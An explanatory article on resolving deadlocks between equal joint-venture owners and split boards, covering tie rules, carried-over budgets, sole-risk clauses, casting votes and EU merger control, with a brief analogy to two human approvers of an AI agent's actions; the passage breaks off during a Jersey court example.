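# Breaking deadlocks between equal co-owners, split boards and human approvers of AI decisions

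## What a deadlock is and why equal partners accept the risk

A deadlock occurs when a group cannot make a decision because each of two sides can block it and neither will yield. Businesses with two equal owners are especially prone to deadlock, as are boards of directors that split evenly. Lawyers and courts have developed a small set of methods for ending one. Some fix in advance what happens if no decision is made. Others give one person an extra vote, refer the dispute to more senior people, or bring in a mediator, an arbitrator or a neutral director. The harshest methods force one owner to buy the other out. The same problem arises when two people must both approve what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does and they disagree. It is much less clear which of the business methods would work there without giving one of the two sole power.

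The usual setting is a joint venture, a business that two or more otherwise separate parties own and govern together. According to *A Theory of Corporate Joint Ventures*, neither statute nor case law clearly defines the term. Some partners only sign a cooperation contract. Most set up a jointly owned company, according to Scherer's (2018) dissertation, *Deadlock Provisions in Equity Joint Venture Agreements*, which goes through the standard clauses one by one.

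Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each own half of a company that runs a packaging plant, and each appoints two of its four directors. Their contract makes the annual budget a reserved matter, a decision that needs the consent of every owner, or of each owner's directors. (Scherer's list of typical reserved matters also includes the annual accounts, the use of profits, the appointment of managers and auditors, mergers and the winding-up of the company.) Alder's directors want to pay for a second production line, but Birch's want to pay down debt. The vote is 2–2, and the company has no new budget.

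Attendance matters as well as votes. A quorum is the minimum number of directors who must be present for a meeting to decide anything, and the Delaware Code sets it at a majority of the total number of directors unless the company's own documents require more. For Alder and Birch that means three. The D.C. Code's *Quorum and voting* and its Northern Mariana Islands equivalent, CNMI Law's *Quorum and Voting*, use the same wording to let the board then act by a majority of the directors present. With four directors present, a motion needs three votes, so 2–2 fails. With three present, it needs only two, so Birch can lose a vote on a matter that the contract does not reserve because one of its directors is absent. If both Birch directors stay away, there is no quorum and the board cannot decide anything.

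The quorum rule exists to stop a fraction of the board from acting for the whole. In a Delaware case, the last remaining director on a three-seat board had issued himself twenty-five million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year, and the court held that he could not validly do so. In a two-owner company, either side can use the same rule to prevent decisions by not turning up. Scherer names four ways in which a deadlock arises: equal owners disagree, a minority owner uses a veto, one of several owners votes against a motion that needs unanimity, or a party boycotts meetings. He calls the first the most common and the boycott the most serious.

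### What the law does with a tie

A tied motion fails unless the owners have agreed otherwise. The American authorities for this are mostly partnership cases, because US courts generally apply partnership law to joint ventures (Landeo and Spier, 2013, *Shotguns and Deadlocks*). Under the standard partnership statutes, each partner has one vote, however much money they put in. Ordinary matters need a majority, and extraordinary ones need everyone's consent. With two partners the distinction hardly matters, because a majority also requires both to agree.

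The Victorian appeal judge Nathaniel Lindley gave the classic statement of the rule in *A Treatise on the Law of Partnership*, writing that if the partners are equally divided, "those who forbid a change must have their way". One partner therefore cannot hire a new servant or dismiss an old one if the other objects. Lindley added that if the lease on the firm's premises runs out, one partner cannot insist on renewing it and staying there. In that case the partner who objects ends an existing arrangement, because the lease had an expiry date. Budgets also expire, which is why some contracts carry the old budget over.

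Large firms avoid deadlock by majority rule, at least for ordinary business. Lindley argued that the majority should win because otherwise a minority could forbid every change, even in trifling details, and perhaps bring the firm to a "dead-lock" that only dissolution could cure. For changes in the nature of the business, he held that the partners must be unanimous. His leading example is *Natusch v. Irving*, from the 1820s, in which a company formed to sell fire and life insurance also began to sell marine insurance. A man with fifteen of its fifty thousand shares objected and won an injunction. Reserved matters give minority owners a similar veto by contract, so a veto does not depend on owning half.

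The modern textbook case is the Idaho Supreme Court's *Summers v. Dooley* (1971). Two men ran a rubbish-collection business, and when either could not work he paid for his own replacement. In 1966 Summers proposed hiring a third man, and Dooley refused. Summers hired the man anyway, paid him himself, and later sued Dooley for $6,000 of the more than $11,000 it had cost him. His claim had some force, since Dooley had kept his share of the profits from the extra man's labour, but the court rejected it. The statute provided that a majority of the partners "may" decide differences over ordinary matters. The court read this as compulsory, quoted Lindley, and found that one partner out of two is not a majority. It also stressed that Dooley had objected throughout, so a partner who objects once and then takes the money might fare worse.

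An equal partner can veto a change even for selfish reasons. In *Covalt v. High* (Court of Appeals of New Mexico, 1983), two partners owned land that they let to a company in which both were officers and shareholders. Covalt left the company for a competitor and then wanted the rent raised. When High did not get the increase, Covalt sued him for damages, but the court held that he had no right to any. Landeo and Spier make the general point that a tied vote blocks a change even when there is proof that the change would benefit the firm or that the objector gains personally from refusing.

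In the cases so far, the partner who said no won, but in *National Biscuit Company v. Stroud*, a 1959 North Carolina case that Landeo and Spier also discuss, he lost. Stroud and Freeman ran a grocery store together. Stroud told the biscuit company that he would not be personally liable for any more bread it sold to the store, but Freeman kept ordering bread and the company kept delivering it. When the partners broke up, Stroud took over the assets, and the company sued him for the unpaid bill of $171.04. Stroud had said no as clearly as Dooley did, but buying bread was part of the store's ordinary business, and each partner had the power to bind the firm in such business. Only a majority could take that power away from Freeman, and Stroud was only half of the partnership.

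The two results are consistent if a tie preserves what the firm was already doing. The change in dispute was hiring a third worker at the Idaho rubbish collectors, which had two, and ending the bread purchases the North Carolina grocers already made. It may have mattered as much that an outside supplier was suing in North Carolina, whereas in Idaho one partner wanted the other to share a cost. A tie can therefore leave one partner free to go on acting over the other's protest, and lawyers can argue at length over which side is proposing the change.

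An owner who benefits from the status quo can therefore preserve it by doing nothing. Landeo and Spier open their study with *Haley v. Talcott*, a Delaware dispute over a restaurant, the Redfin Grill. Talcott had put up the money, and Haley had managed the restaurant, at first without a salary. In 2003 they formed a 50–50 company, which bought the land under the restaurant and leased it to the restaurant at below-market rent. They fell out, and Talcott fired Haley. Haley, who still owned half the company, tried to revoke the lease, but the company could act only unanimously, so he needed Talcott's agreement. He got out only after a court ordered the company dissolved in 2004.

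### Why owners still choose equal shares

Most companies would rather hold a majority stake than an equal one, according to *Decision Making in 50:50 Joint Ventures* (2020), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance memorandum by Philip Zanfagna, Molly Farber and James Bamford, consultants at Water Street Partners. They often settle for equal shares when both sides make roughly equal contributions and neither will cede control. Sometimes the law leaves them little choice, because a country requires local partners to hold at least half.

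Some partners also choose equal ownership for accounting reasons. A company that controls a venture as its majority owner generally has to consolidate it, which means adding all of the venture's debts, sales and costs to its own published accounts. A company that holds between 20% and 50% generally reports only its share of the profit or loss. If each partner owns exactly half, neither has to consolidate the venture.

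The full version of the consultants' article, Ankura's *Who's in Charge?* (2020), adds a reason more directly related to deadlock. It compares 50–50 agreements with agreements in which one partner held between 40% and 49%. Moving from 49% to 50% typically brought a large increase in voting power, including a say over plans and budgets, changes to important policies and the admission of new partners. An owner who insists on the last one per cent gains a veto but has to accept that the other owner will have one too.

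Ankura also looked at the 600 largest joint ventures formed since 1990. The 50–50 split was the most common ownership structure, and ventures with that split lasted longer on average than others. The article also cites a 1991 analysis of 49 cross-border ventures, in which those with equal shares were more likely to meet their owners' objectives than two-party ventures with unequal shares. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because well-matched partners may be more likely to choose equal shares, and a venture can also last a long time because neither owner has a way out.

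Ankura's list of the risks of equal ownership includes gridlock, a lack of clear accountability because neither owner has to make the venture succeed, and managers who play the owners off against each other to promote their own growth plans. *The Board Can Make or Break a Joint Venture* (Gore-Randall and Daniel, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy BCG in which boards that lacked clear decision rights, among other things, were part of the trouble in as many as one in three failed joint ventures. Those board problems are broader than deadlock, and the survey does not show how many of the failures began with a tied vote.

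### What equal owners put in their contracts

Ankura expected partners who accept this risk to plan for it carefully, and reviewed 30 agreements for 50–50 joint ventures to check. The review covered 38 kinds of decision, including amendments to the agreement itself, budgets, and contracts with the owners' affiliates. Almost all of the ventures required both owners to agree on a broad range of these decisions. Mechanisms for resolving disagreements were less common. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

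| Device in the agreement | Share of agreements | Number out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal escalation (more senior people negotiate) | 80% | 24 |
| Binding arbitration (a neutral person or panel gives a ruling) | 57% | 17 |
| Tailored mechanism, such as carrying over last year's budget | 43% | 13 |
| Exit, by buyout or dissolution | 27% | 8 |
| Non-binding mediation (a neutral person helps the parties agree) | 17% | 5 |

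The percentages add up to more than 100% because an agreement can contain several devices. Six of the thirty did not even provide for escalation. Perhaps most surprisingly, Ankura found that equal owners were no more likely to allow exit on deadlock, although they are the most exposed to a stalemate. Exit was allowed in 27% of equal two-party ventures and 28% of unequal ones. Of the agreements, 61% had no rule for decisions that the contract did not mention.

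With only thirty contracts, a count of eight is statistically compatible with a true share of about 14% to 44%. That range assumes a random sample, but these contracts came from a consultancy's own database. The consultancy also advises companies on drafting such clauses, which gives it some interest in finding the existing ones poor. The larger limit is that the review counted clauses but did not record how often the ventures deadlocked, or whether a device worked when somebody used it. Landeo and Spier looked for field data on how deadlocks end, reported in 2013 that there was none, and turned to laboratory experiments instead.

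### Two approvers and three questions

An approver is a person whose consent an AI system needs before it may act, or before an organisation may deploy it. Two approvers who must both consent are in much the same position as Alder and Birch. Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers proposes to take a database offline for three hours to close a security hole. The head of security approves, but the head of operations refuses because customers would lose service. If a tied motion fails, the agent does nothing and the hole stays open. Now suppose the agent is already working on the database and one approver wants it to stop. As with the grocers, it is unclear how Lindley's rule applies until somebody settles whether stopping or continuing is the change.

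Any method of ending such a stalemate, in a company or between approvers, can be judged by three questions. The first is whether it always produces a decision. Escalation does not if the chief executives disagree as their subordinates did, and mediation cannot guarantee a decision because a mediator cannot impose one. Arbitration does eventually produce one, but Ankura warns that standard dispute clauses may be too cumbersome for disputes over budgets and senior appointments, which come up in the ordinary course of business.

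Sometimes the contract names who has the last word. Often one has to work it out from another rule, such as one that makes a second meeting valid whoever attends. Scherer thinks this rule is usually the better answer to a boycott, since it pressures the absent owner to return. But if that owner still stays away, the other can alone pass whatever was on the agenda, so many partners refuse the clause.

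A party may manufacture a deadlock, creating or prolonging a disagreement because it gains from the procedure that the disagreement triggers. Landeo and Spier give the example of two owners, one of whom becomes too ill to run the business alone. If the contract lets either owner name a price at which the other must buy or sell, the healthy one can provoke a disagreement, name a low price, and expect the sick one to sell. Scherer sees the same danger where one partner lacks the cash to buy the other out. He also notes that if a contract treats every missed meeting as a deadlock, a partner can trigger the procedure by not attending.

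His model clauses are meant to make this harder. One version counts a dispute as a deadlock only if it concerns more than €500,000 or goes beyond day-to-day business. Another uses a list of reserved matters, and the partners can also require that the motion fail at two successive meetings. An optional sentence excludes meetings that lacked a quorum because the person who proposed the motion did not attend. But under the first version, a smaller day-to-day dispute cannot trigger the deadlock procedure, so the motion fails. Scherer also warns that qualifying words like "substantial" give the partners one more thing to disagree about.

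## Rules for what happens while the parties disagree

A business keeps running while its owners disagree, so it needs a default rule for what happens, including what it may spend, if they reach no decision. If the contract contains no other default, a motion fails when the vote is tied. Defaults matter most where nearly every decision needs both owners' approval. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, a joint venture between the oil companies Chevron and Phillips 66 with sales of about $12.5 billion in 2025, each owner appoints three voting representatives, and every board decision needs the approval of at least one from each side.

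A default also affects the terms of any deal the owners reach. Neither owner will accept a deal that is worse for it than the default, and the owner that would suffer less if talks failed can hold out for more.

### How the default changes the bargain

Suppose last year's budget for the packaging plant, which Alder and Birch own equally, included a regular loan repayment but nothing for a new production line. Alder would use most of the new line's output. Birch has guaranteed the loan and wants it repaid. The table gives invented figures for what each would gain over the coming year, in millions of dollars.

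| Outcome | Alder | Birch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They build the new line | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Last year's budget continues | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Spending stops and the plant closes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assume that the owners can pay each other for consent, for instance by changing how they share the profit, and that they split equally whatever they gain by agreeing. (An equal split is a common simplification in bargaining theory.)

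If last year's budget continues, Alder gets $4 million and Birch gets $8 million without a deal. Building the line adds only $2 million to the total, which they split equally, so Alder ends up with $5 million and Birch with $9 million. These amounts include the $5 million Alder pays Birch for its consent. If spending stops instead, both get nothing without a deal, so they split the whole $14 million equally. Each ends up with $7 million, and Alder pays Birch only $3 million. They build the same line either way, but Alder ends up with $2 million more if the default is to stop spending.

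A default that stops spending favours the owner better able to survive a closure. If Birch bought its own boxes from the plant and a shutdown would cost it a further $2 million, Alder's payment would fall to $2 million by the same arithmetic.

Sometimes the owners cannot pay each other, or are too angry to try. In that case, if last year's budget continues, Birch blocks the line, because building it would take Birch from 8 to 4. If spending stops instead, each owner would rather accept the other's plan than close the plant. Each may therefore wait for the other to give in, and the plant may close while they wait.

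### Carried-over budgets and agreed plans

Most contract drafters who address what happens during a deadlock keep existing arrangements in place. In *Joint Ventures 2025*, lawyers at the firm Holland & Knight list "status quo prevails" among the common ways to handle a deadlock, with the old budget as their example (Bakar, Jackson and colleagues, 2025). Ankura found budget carry-over in nine of its thirty agreements between equal owners, and describes it as a stop-gap that keeps the venture operating while the board negotiates.

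Freezing the budget during a disagreement favors an owner who wants to spend less, because the same money buys less as costs rise. If costs rise by 4% a year, a budget held at $10 million buys about 11% less after three years. Some contracts therefore increase the budget by a percentage, often linked to inflation.

Law Insider's *Budget Deadlock Sample Clauses*, an online collection of contract wording, has several other versions. One allows for higher taxes, staff costs and similar items but caps the increase at 5%. It also applies if the meeting lacks a quorum and nobody assembles one for thirty days. Another falls back on a five-year budget the committee approved earlier, plus whatever the project's operator recommends in good faith as necessary to meet the law and normal industry practice. An owner that is also the operator therefore has some power to increase spending during a dispute.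 A mining venture falls back on its plan for the whole life of the mine.

A default budget is of little use if an owner can refuse to pay for it. Bakar and colleagues note that owners must typically put in money when an approved budget calls for it, or for unavoidable costs such as taxes and loan repayments. They add that an owner who fails to pay may lose part of its stake or its votes. Whether a carried-over budget counts as "approved" is worth settling in the contract. One clause on Law Insider's page does so by barring owners from refusing to pay their share of expenses the committee approved in the earlier multi-year budget.

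The owners can also agree on a plan before a dispute arises. Ankura suggests an initial business plan of two to five years that commits each side to funding and services, or technical milestones that trigger further investment once the venture meets them. Such a plan can reverse the bargaining positions. If a binding plan had included the new line, Birch would need Alder's consent to cancel it. Alder would get its 10 without paying anything, and Birch would get 4, less than half of what it could expect under a carried-over budget. However, Birch might have asked for something in return when it signed the plan.

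### Letting one owner go ahead alone

A sole-risk clause lets one owner carry out, at its own cost and for its own profit, a project the other has refused to approve. The clause strengthens the willing owner in negotiations even if it is never used, because the other owner can decline to share in the project but can no longer block it. It also protects an owner that is short of cash, because staying out of the project does not reduce its share of the main business.

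Ankura reports that 12% of equal ventures have such clauses. Since 12% of thirty agreements is not a whole number, the figure may come from a slightly different set. The clauses are more common in oil and gas exploration and in ventures that commercialise technology, where partners can separate one project's costs and revenues from the rest.

Ankura's *When Partners Can Punt Disputes to a Third Party* (2023) describes a six-partner oil and gas venture in Australia that uses a sole-risk clause. Partners who vote for a new well can drill it without the others, and bear all the costs and risks. If the new well reduces the output capacity of the existing ones, the partners who drilled it must compensate those who stayed out. If the two sides cannot agree on the size of the loss, they jointly appoint a petroleum engineer to determine it. A sole-risk clause may therefore suit a project that does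 some harm to the main business, as long as somebody can measure the harm. The contract should also cover whether the reluctant partner can join later, and on what terms the project may use the venture's staff or technology.

Alder might be able to build its line at its sole risk if it put up a separate building and kept separate accounts. This would be much harder if the new line needed the same power supply, warehouse and workers as the old one. Sole risk does not work for decisions that cannot be split, so those need another default. For example, the owners cannot appoint a chief executive for half of the plant, sell the company to a buyer that only one of them accepts, or take out a company loan that binds only Alder. Similarly, an AI system cannot take a database offline for only one of its two approvers.

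### Why directors may keep a policy that they all think worse

Alder and Birch disagree about what is best for the plant. But a board can also get stuck when all its directors agree that a change would be an improvement. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain how.

In the model, a board of more than two directors votes twice. At each vote, one alternative needs a strict majority to replace the policy in place. Whichever policy is in place after the first vote faces a new alternative at the second. All directors agree on each policy's value, which is between 0 and 1, but some directors also favour certain types of policy. For example, a director who represents an activist investor might favour a chief executive with a record of selling off divisions. A director gets an extra benefit, *b*, while a policy of the type they favour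 is in place. The next alternative has probability *p* of being the type a given director favours. Directors give the second period a weight of *δ* relative to the first, and *δ* can be more than 1 because the second period may last longer. Donaldson and colleagues call a board diverse if no majority of its directors favours the same type of policy.

Solving the model backwards starts with the last vote, when most directors on a diverse board have no bias toward either option. The board therefore picks the one with the higher value.

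Now go back to the first vote, and suppose that neither option is anybody's favourite. Each director knows that her own favourite may come up next time, and that her colleagues will accept it only if it is better than the policy then in place. A weak policy is easier to beat. If the policy in place has value *v*, a new alternative beats it with probability 1 − *v*. Voting for a better policy today therefore brings a gain now, and some gain later, but reduces each director's chance of getting her favourite. When the policy in place has value *v₀* and the alternative has a higher value *v₁*, the board keeps the worse one if

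*pb* ≥ 1/*δ* + (*v₀* + *v₁*)/2.

For example, take three directors with *p* = 1/3, *b* = 3 and *δ* = 2, a current policy worth 0.2 and an alternative worth 0.6. The left side is 1 and the right side is 0.9. Each director expects a total of 2.84 from keeping the current policy and 2.76 from replacing it, so all three vote to keep it even though they agree that the alternative is three times as good.

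The same condition can lead a board to replace a good policy with a worse one that will be easier to remove later. Donaldson and colleagues suggest this may be why some boards dismiss a chief executive before finding a permanent successor. They cite Uber's 2017 search for a chief executive, when Bloomberg reported a view that Travis Kalanick, a director and former chief executive, would prefer a weak appointee because it would improve his own chance of a comeback.

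Only a very strong bias produces this result. On a three-member board, *p* cannot exceed one third, because the probabilities of each director's favourite coming up cannot add up to more than 1. If both periods count equally, the condition then requires *b* to be at least three times the gap between the worst possible policy and the best. On a nine-member board, *b* would have to be at least nine times the gap. A bias that strong is plausible for a founder who wants his job back, but less so for an independent director with a mild preference. It is hard to check how often real boards behave this way, since they seldom publish their votes.

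The model has consequences for who should sit on a board and for how long.

- **Diversity.** If a majority of directors favour the same type of policy, they know that they will win later votes too, and have no reason to keep a weak policy in place. But they will also choose their favourites at the shareholders' expense. Shareholders therefore do better with a diverse board if biases are small and with a like-minded one if they are large. Diversity here means only that directors favour different policies, so the model leaves out any better ideas or information that a varied board might have. Donaldson and colleagues cite studies in which companies with more diverse boards change their policies less, but they concede that other explanations would fit, such as directors who vote out of spite.
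- **Tenure.** Directors who will soon leave have less reason to vote strategically. In the example, reducing *δ* from 2 to 1 raises the right side of the condition to 1.4, and the board adopts the better policy. What matters is how long directors still expect to serve, and the effect is weaker if they care about the company's policies after they leave.
- **Appointments.** A director who expects to help choose new colleagues can hope for a friendly majority later, so she has less need to block good policies now. For some values in the model, shareholders do best by giving the existing directors just enough power over appointments to prevent deadlock, and by sharing it among a bare majority of them. Otherwise they should give them none. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Deadlock on the Board*, a summary that the same three professors wrote of an earlier version, adds a warning about chief executives with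 a say over appointments. They may favour a director who will not get along with the others, because a deadlocked board will struggle to fire them.

### Why "no action" favours whoever likes things as they are

Two equal owners each have a veto, so majority voting does not describe them. Donaldson and colleagues contrast their model with a 2016 one by Dziuda and Loeper, in which voters do have vetoes. In the 2016 model, a voter may reject a change that she thinks is useful for now, because it would become the default and she might be unable to reverse it later. A carry-over clause creates the same worry. Birch might be happy to pay for an extra shift during one busy season but refuse because the larger budget would carry over into the next year.

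Donaldson and colleagues also extend their model to two directors who vote repeatedly, with no last vote, and must both agree to any change. They start with a worthless policy that neither likes, and each new alternative suits one director or the other. If their biases are large enough, they keep the worthless policy until a valuable enough alternative comes along. Once they adopt a policy that suits one director, they replace it only with better ones that suit the same director. Because the first concession is permanent, each director has a reason to wait. A drafter who picks a default that both sides hate may therefore not get the quick agreement they hoped to force.

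If one side likes the default, it has even less reason to compromise. Under last year's budget, Birch gets its $8 million while the talks go on, but Alder goes without the extra $6 million the line would bring it. Birch could lose this advantage if, for example, the plant's contract with its main customer came up for renewal. "No action" would then mean losing the customer, and Alder might be the side better able to wait.

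## Casting votes

A casting vote is an extra vote, usually the chair's, that counts only in a tie. It is cheap and quick, and it produces a decision whenever the meeting is valid. But when there are only two sides, every disagreement ends in a tie, so the side with the casting vote always wins. A casting vote can therefore let an owner who wants a change push it through, whereas a carried-over budget protects the owner who likes things as they are.

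### What happens to the other vote

Suppose Alder and Birch each appoint one director to the packaging plant's board, and Alder's director always chairs it. The two directors can vote on a motion in only four ways.

| Alder's vote | Birch's vote | Result with no casting vote | Result if Alder has the casting vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | Passes | Passes |
| For | Against | Fails | Passes |
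| Against | For | Fails | Fails |
| Against | Against | Fails | Fails |

The casting vote changes one of the four results, but that was the only case in which Birch could stop something Alder wanted. In the last column, the motion passes whenever Alder votes for it and fails whenever Alder votes against it, so Birch's vote makes no difference. The same would happen if two people had to both approve an AI agent's actions and one of them had the casting vote. The other's consent would no longer be necessary, and any mistake the first approved would go through.

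The casting vote can also be worth a lot of money. The new production line would bring Alder $10 million and Birch $4 million, while last year's budget would bring Alder $4 million and Birch $8 million. A veto let Birch bargain for $9 million. If Alder has the casting vote, it builds the line without paying Birch anything, and Birch gets $4 million. Birch cannot pay Alder enough to stop the line, because stopping it is worth $4 million to Birch and would cost Alder $6 million.

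If Birch had the casting vote instead, it would gain nothing in this dispute, because a tie already keeps last year's budget, which is what Birch wants. An owner that mostly wants to keep things as they are therefore gains little from having a casting vote, but it can lose a great deal if the other owner gets one.

With more than two voters, the side with the casting vote can still lose. If each owner has two directors, Alder's chair decides every 2–2 vote. But if Alder's second director sides with Birch, Alder loses 3–1 and the casting vote is not used.

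Germany's larger companies work on this principle. Under the Co-Determination Act of 1976, employees in companies with more than 2,000 employees elect half of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. The chair has a double vote in a tie, which according to the trade union IG Metall means that the shareholders always have one more vote. (Coal and steel companies have a separate law, which adds a neutral member instead.) On a board of twelve, six shareholder representatives who vote together will win 7–6. If one of them votes with the employees, the employees win 7–5. The employees therefore cannot block a decision on their own, and to win a disputed vote they must persuade a shareholder representative. Birch cannot hope to win this way if Alder sends only one director.

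### When both owners keep control

In EU merger law, the weight of a casting vote has practical consequences because the authorities' powers over a deal depend partly on who will control the company. The main guidance is the European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), which is still listed in the Commission's *Mergers Notices and Guidelines*. Under the notice, two or more owners have joint control if each can block strategic decisions, mainly those on the budget, the business plan, major investments and senior managers. One owner has sole control if it can impose such decisions or is the only one able to block them. The clearest case of joint control is a company with two owners who have equal votes and no casting vote.

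Paragraph 82 of the notice deals with casting votes directly. If only one parent company has a casting vote, that company normally has sole control. Joint control can survive, however, if the vote is of little practical use, and the Commission gives four examples of how this might happen:

- The parent can use the vote only after a series of stages of arbitration and attempts at reconciliation.
- The vote covers only a very limited field.
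- Using it triggers a put option, the other parent's right to force a purchase of its shares, and this would be a serious financial burden.
- The parents depend on each other so much that the one with the vote is unlikely to use it.

The Commission is stricter about vetoes than about casting votes. An owner that can veto the budget has joint control even if it never uses the veto. With a casting vote, the Commission also considers how likely the owner is to use it.

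Requiring arbitration and reconciliation before a casting vote helps the other owner because the delay is worth money to it. Suppose Alder must go through three months of talks before it can use its casting vote on the new line. Without a deal, Birch gets $8 million a year for three months and $4 million a year for nine, or $5 million in total. Alder gets $8.5 million by the same arithmetic. Building at once would add $0.5 million to the owners' combined total. If they split that gain equally, Birch gets $5.25 million, which is more than the $4 million it would get if Alder could vote at once but far less than the $9 million it can get with a veto.

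A three-month delay comes much closer to a veto when the decision is urgent, such as whether to bid for a contract when bidding closes in two months. If the decision can wait, Alder can sit through the meetings knowing that it will win, and the Commission's example looks generous. Arbitration normally ends in a binding ruling, so it is also unclear what a casting vote could decide afterwards. The Commission presumably meant a less final procedure.

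How much control a casting vote gives depends on which decisions it covers. If Alder's casting vote applied only to the choice of haulier, the owners would still jointly control the plant's strategy, but if it applied to the budget, Birch would lose its say over most of what the plant does.

The outcome of the European Commission's *Case No IV/M.425* (1994) depended partly on a casting vote. British Telecommunications (BT) and the Spanish bank Banco Santander planned a company to sell data-network services in Spain. Each would own half the shares and appoint three directors, but BT's chairman would have a casting vote. For the first three years he could not use it on certain subjects, including compulsory redundancies, network investment and major bids for customers. Mergers, new shareholders and several other matters also required Santander's consent, and the three-year limit did not apply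 to these.

The Commission concluded that BT had sole control. Santander could influence how the company did business for three years at most, which was too short when the business plan covered ten. Its remaining consent rights would protect its investment but not give it a decisive say over the business. Besides the casting vote, the Commission relied on BT's power to approve a new business plan after three years by a simple majority of the shareholders' votes, most of which BT had despite the equal shareholding. If the plan needed extra money and Santander chose not to contribute, Santander's stake would shrink.

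Santander also had a put option. From the fourth year it could require BT to buy its shares, once a year for six years. The Commission thought this option too weak to deter BT from overruling Santander. The minimum price in the fourth year was small for BT, which had a worldwide turnover of about 18 billion ECU (the currency unit that preceded the euro). A higher price would mean the business had better prospects, which BT was well placed to exploit.

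That last argument applies to any put option at a fair price. Suppose forcing the new line through is worth $6 million to Alder, but Birch may then make Alder buy Birch's half of the plant for $30 million. If the half is worth $30 million to Alder, Alder loses nothing on the purchase and only has to raise the money. If the price is $40 million, Alder would lose $10 million on the purchase and would rather not build the line. A put option therefore restrains the owner with the casting vote only if that owner would overpay or would struggle to find the cash.

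An inflated price could instead encourage Birch to manufacture deadlocks. Birch could oppose every proposal in the hope that Alder would eventually use its casting vote, which would let Birch exercise its put option and make Alder buy it out at a $10 million premium.

The European Commission's *IV/M.553* (1995) concerned Holland Media Groep, a Dutch television venture whose owners depended on each other. The broadcaster RTL held 51%, and the broadcaster Veronica and the programme producer Endemol held the other 49%. The companies read their agreement as giving RTL a casting vote if the partners failed to reconcile their differences despite their best efforts. The Commission decided that even on this reading the partners had joint control. The venture combined RTL's two channels with Veronica's and relied on Endemol for programmes, so it could work only if the partners agreed on the most important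 strategic decisions. RTL would use its casting vote only in unusual situations.

The case is a fairly weak precedent, because the Commission added that it would have assessed the deal the same way if RTL had sole control. Dependence can also fade, since a partner that has already transferred its channel to the venture has less to withhold than one whose programmes the venture needs every week. Partners who rely on this protection should therefore ask what each will still be contributing in five years.

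Dependence can also restrain an owner when the contract gives the other side no veto. The Commission's 2008 notice describes a majority shareholder that provides only money and a minority shareholder that has the know-how and plays a major role in running the business. The majority shareholder cannot enforce its position, so the two must cooperate. Similarly, if only Birch's engineers knew how to run the plant, Alder could use its casting vote to adopt a plan and then find that nobody would carry it out.

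The Commission's test is meant to determine which deals the merger rules cover, not whether an arrangement is fair. In the BT case, the finding of sole control took the deal outside the EU rules, because the Commission had to count only the turnover of BT and of the Santander subsidiary that became the venture, and the subsidiary was too small. Santander may have been content with three years of strong protection and then a way out, but its position was quite different from that of an equal owner with a lasting veto.

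### Limiting the vote by subject, amount or year

Most practical versions limit the casting vote to certain subjects. Ankura describes a biofuels venture in which one partner contributed substantial local assets and would agree to the deal only if it had extra voting rights over planning and funding for those assets. The consultancy thinks a casting vote may also be justified if one owner has special technical expertise or its own operations are closely tied to the venture's assets.

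Owners can also each have the final say on different subjects. Shell and the Brazilian company Cosan did this in Raízen, the fuel business they formed in 2010. They set up separate ventures and owned each one equally, but Shell had 51% of the votes in the venture that ran refineries and petrol stations, and Cosan had 51% in the one that made biofuels. In a Chinese car-making venture, the board let a sales committee controlled by the European partner choose and manage dealers. This allowed the partner to protect its brand without taking over the factory.

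Dividing casting votes by subject lets each owner decide the questions it cares about most, but some questions belong to more than one subject. If Alder has the casting vote on machinery and Birch on staffing, both can claim the right to decide on a machine that replaces ten workers. Unless the contract names someone to classify disputes, they would first have to agree which subject the decision belongs to.

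The contract can also limit the casting vote by amount. Ankura's example is a chemical venture in the Middle East, where the chair of the board has a casting vote on "mid-level" financial decisions. These include changes of 5% to 10% to the approved operating budget and capital projects worth $1 million to $3 million. Larger decisions presumably need both owners, and managers can make the smaller ones.

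Such limits give people a reason to adjust a proposal until it fits. An owner who expects the other owner to reject a $5 million project can present it as two $2.5 million projects, and someone can slightly enlarge a $900,000 project to reach the lower limit. A contract can address splitting by treating related projects as one, though the owners may then argue about which projects are related.

In the Middle Eastern venture, the right to appoint the chair also passes from one owner to the other every year, and the casting vote goes with it. *Joint ventures in the clean energy sector* (Small, 2025) recommends alternating the chair to ease the fear that a casting vote gives one partner effective majority control. Over two years the owners have equal power, but in any one year one of them can decide alone, so each has a reason to care which year a question comes up.

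Suppose the plant adopts the same rule, and Birch has the chair until the end of December. At the start of September, Alder's engineers, who maintain the machinery, discover that a filling machine is wearing out. It wastes $40,000 of product a month, and the owners split the loss equally. A replacement costs $2 million, so the chair can choose the model if the owners disagree. Each owner would be $200,000 better off with its preferred model than with the other's.

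If Alder reports the fault at once, Birch chooses the machine. If Alder keeps quiet until January, it loses $80,000 through waste but gets its own choice, and is $120,000 better off overall. Birch loses $280,000 through its half of the waste and the difference between the two models. Together the owners are $160,000 worse off. On the same figures, Alder would gain by keeping quiet whenever it had less than ten months to wait.

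Alder can do this only because Birch doesn't know about the fault. If Birch knew, it could put the replacement to a vote in September and win. Alder would then need some other way to delay the decision, such as asking for another report. Birch has the opposite incentive as its year ends, and may rush through decisions in December that would be better made in the spring.

Shorter terms would reduce the gain from waiting, because a delay of a few weeks rarely harms either owner much, but they would also make it easier to wait. Alternatively, the casting vote could pass to the other owner after each use. Alder would then gain nothing by waiting for January, but it could oppose a trivial proposal to make Birch use its turn, and then bring forward the decision it cared about. Rotation works best when there are many decisions of similar size, so that each owner wins some and loses some. It is a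 poor way to decide whether to sell the plant, because the sale happens only once and the next chair cannot reverse it.

### Staying away from the meeting

The other side can sometimes defeat a casting vote by preventing a valid meeting. This happened at Global Gold Consolidated Resources, a Jersey company set up in 2011 to develop gold mines in Armenia. An American company, Global Gold, owned 51% and Consolidated Resources Armenia owned 49%. The board had one director from each side. Global Gold's director, Van Krikorian, was chairman and had a casting vote at both board and shareholders' meetings, according to the Jersey Court of Appeal's *Consolidated Resources Armenia -v- Global Gold and Others* (2015).

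Global Gold had the casting vote and a majority of the shares, but the board needed two directors for a quorum. In February 2014 Krikorian called a board meeting and a shareholders' meeting, and the other director, Caralapati Premraj, did not attend. Without a quorum, the board could not hold a valid vote, so there was no tie for Krikorian to break.

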